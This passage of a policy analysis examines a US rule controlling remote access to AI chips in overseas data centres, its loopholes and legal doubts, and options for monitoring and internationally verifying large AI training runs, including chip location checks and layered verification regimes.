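The capacity limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. It is easy to apply when one operator has linked its own sites, but much harder when a customer links sites owned by different companies. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of eight unrelated companies and train one model across all of them using low-communication methods. The eight sites would then arguably be linked, but none of their owners would know it. The 5,600 rented chips would be enough for 10^26 FLOP in nine months with 8-bit numbers.

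It is also unclear whose rentals count towards the limit. The Bureau's description of the control refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in another to compute for "companies". If five unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s at one site, each has about 7.9 million TPP, below the limit, but together they have almost 40 million. Morrison Foerster advises industry to comment on both the limit and the method of adding up capacity.

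The rule applies even to chips that left the United States years ago. If a data centre starts supplying a covered customer after the chips were exported, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original sale. The owner or operator can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

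Commercial recommender systems are exempt, which leaves a gap. A Chinese online shop could rent 5,000 chips, claim they were for its recommender, and use them to train a language model. Detecting training with a power meter would not show that the claim was false, because recommenders need training too.

The table applies the test to hypothetical customers of a Malaysian data centre.

| Customer | H100s rented | Does the remote access control apply? |
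|---|---|---|
| Chinese company training a language model | 2,400 | Yes |
| The same company with a smaller order | 700 | No, because it has only about 11 million TPP |
| Chinese online shop running a recommender | 5,000 | No, because the use is exempt |
| Singapore company with a parent in Beijing | 1,000 | Yes, if the supplier knows about the parent |
| British developer training a model above 10^26 FLOP | 40,000 | No, because of where its headquarters are |

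The last customer has by far the largest training run, but the control on remote access doesn't cover it. The rule's other main part could still affect the site, because exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Chips for American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

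### What the rule reveals about training

The US government should learn a good deal from licence applications and monthly reports about which companies have large clusters in the five countries. Applications for remote access should also identify the Chinese customers that want more than about 760 H100s, and the sites that would serve them. Before this rule, officials had to get this information from investigations or newspapers.

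Regulators will still learn little about training, because the rule restricts access by customer and doesn't require anyone to report a training run, before or after it happens. Once a data centre has a licence to supply a Chinese customer with 6,000 H100s, the customer could use them to serve a chatbot or to train a model above 10^26 FLOP in nine months with 8-bit numbers, and the rule itself would not require anyone to report which. Most developers from other countries don't need a licence to rent compute at all.

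The Bureau could collect more information without a new law by attaching conditions to the licences it grants. A January 2026 licensing policy that allows some sales of advanced chips to China already requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter to give the government a list of remote users in China and several other countries (Federal Register, 2026). A similar condition on data centres could require them to report chip-hours for each large customer and to ask for a notification receipt before a covered run. This would reach foreign providers that an American monitoring law could not bind directly, but only those that need a licence.

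### Objections and legal doubts

Critics can easily call the January policy inconsistent. The United States will consider selling some advanced chips to buyers in China, yet it now restricts what a Malaysian data centre may rent to the same companies. The two policies would be consistent if the government approved and refused similar customers under both, but outsiders can't predict whether it will, because it reviews applications case by case.

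Data-centre owners will probably object that the limit is too low. A cluster of 760 H100s is ordinary commercial capacity in 2026 and far too small for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A higher limit would spare more ordinary business but make it easier to split a large run across rentals that each stay below the limit. Chinese customers may move to providers that use Chinese chips, and BIS would no longer be able to monitor them. Some doubt that BIS was ready for the rule, which it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

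The first legal doubt is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives Commerce power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items but does not mention remote access. The rule stays within the Act's wording by regulating the chips. For chips already in place, it relies on a definition in the regulations that counts a change of end use or end user within a country as a transfer. A Malaysian operator that accepts a large Chinese customer would therefore make a transfer even though no chips move, an interpretation a court might find strained.

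The argument is weaker still for a data centre whose Chinese customer was there before 19 November, because nothing has changed since. That may be why the Bureau threatens such sites with future restrictions instead of saying they have broken the law. But it also makes claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". According to the Wiley guide, the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when it rented to Chinese customers would have a strong argument against a penalty.

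Courts may not consider the question for some time, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the usual ways to challenge federal rules. It is more likely to come up when the government penalises someone.

Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't yet. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. The current bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027. It would strengthen the legal basis for rules like the November one, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to report training runs.

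### When one country monitors and others don't

A developer may move a training run abroad to hide it, or because it would rather not share its plans with a government. Copying the model is quick, but finding chips to train it takes much longer, since a run of 10^26 FLOP occupies thousands of H100s for months. Controlling the supply of chips is therefore the main way to discourage developers from moving runs to unregulated countries.

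American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and Congress could require Amazon and Microsoft to report on their data centres in Europe as well as those in Virginia. Foreign providers are harder to regulate, but the US government can make reporting a condition of export licences for new American chips. Buyers can't avoid this by ordering from a factory in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. The November rule keeps that provision's worldwide scope.

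US export licences give the government the least influence over chips that a foreign provider already owns. A condition on the next shipment doesn't bind a company that has no plans to buy more, and the hardware lasts for years. The licences also don't cover smuggled or Chinese-made chips. Adding more conditions gives buyers more reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and that the possible consequences include import restrictions and tighter chip controls. These threats may persuade a government to forbid smuggling, but they are less likely to produce accurate monthly reports from an agency that sees the work as a favour to the United States. A monitoring regime therefore needs partners that want the information themselves.

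### What mutual recognition would need

Under mutual recognition, each country would accept a report filed in the other instead of requiring its own. This would spare providers from filing twice and answer part of the French complaint about Washington collecting French companies' plans.

Monitoring data centres in several countries would work only if the countries could add up their records. Suppose the three clusters of 40,000 chips in the earlier example were in Britain, Norway and Japan. Each regulator would record only about half the chip-hours at which it would start asking questions, although the total would be well over that limit. The countries need the same cut-off for clusters, the same units and one customer number for all companies with the same ultimate owner. They don't need to exchange employees' names, which avoids most conflicts with data-protection law.

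The regulator in the country where the chips are should collect the record, because it can inspect the site. It would then send the customer number, chip-hours and dates to the regulator in the customer's home country, which can question the customer. Both regulators need a deadline for answering requests. The United States and Singapore had good reason to cooperate on Megaspeed and visited the company together, but Singapore says it received "limited information or assistance" after asking for help in September 2025, according to Public Trust Tracker.

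Banking offers two models for cooperation between countries. The Egmont Group is a network through which more than 170 national agencies exchange the reports of suspicious payments they collect. The Financial Action Task Force sends experts from its member countries to assess one another's anti-money-laundering systems, and publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses. Regulators could use a similar list to decide which countries' reports on training runs to recognise. But neither the EU nor any American state yet requires cloud providers to report training runs, so there are few reports to recognise.

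### Checking where chips are

If a chip could prove where it was, regulators could detect smuggling without visiting every data centre. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in key and sends it back. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals can't travel faster than light. They travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer four milliseconds after sending the number, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away by cable, or 600 if the operator has a link that carries signals at the speed of light.

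A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not respond to a server in Singapore in less than 17 milliseconds by any route. An operator can delay a response but can't speed it up. Its best option is to extract the chip's signing key and keep it in a device near the server. This is a real danger, because researchers with physical access and cheap equipment have already forged attestations. The method is also too coarse for many borders. The area within 400 kilometres of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

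Regulators could use location checks to verify a register of clusters. If a company had declared 48,000 chips at a site and the checks located 12,000 more nearby, the regulator would know that the declaration was wrong. But a location check can't show who is using a chip. The 2,400 chips in the Wall Street Journal's story would have passed every check because they never left Malaysia.

US law doesn't yet require any of this. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks. The Chip Security Act, a bill from Senator Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House, would make them compulsory on exported advanced chips and require exporters to report diversion. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it faces the 3 January deadline. Nvidia offers location checking in its fleet software, but installation is optional and smugglers presumably won't install it.

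In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Features that the US government requires in exported chips can help it enforce its own rules, but China is unlikely to accept data from them as neutral evidence under a joint agreement.

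### Verification between rivals

Allies can recognise each other's regulators, but the United States and China would each have to assume that the other government might help a developer hide its training run. Each would therefore need evidence that the other couldn't falsify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed studies of how to get such evidence. It examines rules for work that uses thousands of advanced chips and describes six largely independent layers of verification.

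One of the six layers is security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, which avoids having to trust the chip maker. One kind can record network traffic, and another can measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three layers depend on people and include protected channels for whistleblowers.

Using many layers guards against the failure of any one. If each of six layers had only a 50% chance of detecting a hidden run, and their failures were unrelated, a developer would escape all six about 1.6% of the time. Assuming unrelated failures is optimistic, since a government that moved a project to a secret site would defeat every device at the declared ones. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse. On present evidence, the layers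 that rely on people are closer to use than those that rely on chips.

Scher and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter regime in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those above 10^22. Countries would move every cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. They would also track new chips from the factory. Inspectors could demand access to suspected secret sites.

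A group of 16 H100s, at the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the low limit leaves a wide margin for better algorithms and for clusters that work together. It would also require far more inspections than a cut-off of 5,000 H100 equivalents and cover many universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

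An agreement only to monitor could start with much less. The two governments could exchange lists of large clusters and advance notices of covered runs, without limiting what either side trains. They would still need a source of evidence, but a mistake would do less harm. If one side failed to report a run, the other would lose some warning time, whereas under a ban it might fall behind for good by obeying.

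### The initiatives of late 2026

No publicly known diplomacy so far includes a way to verify anything about training. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Each government would choose what to report through the channel.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders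 agree on human control of military SI* (2026). A promise about military decisions is very hard to verify from outside, and chip records would not help.

Britain's plan offers slightly more to build on. In a speech that his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact". Britain will pursue it in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China.

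| Initiative | What it offers | Means of verification |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | Talks and a channel for incidents | None announced |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" and human control of AI | None announced |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks | Independent checks, not yet defined |

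Independent checks could range from a company hiring its own auditor to foreign inspectors reading job logs. If Britain wants the checks to cover training, a list of data centres is probably the easiest place to start. The 1972 arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to count missile launchers, and the two countries didn't agree to regular inspections on the ground until 1987. Satellites can also find large data centres, since 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts and a great deal of cooling equipment. But satellite images can't show whether a data centre is running one training run or three, so the G20 would eventually face the same argument over inspections on the ground.
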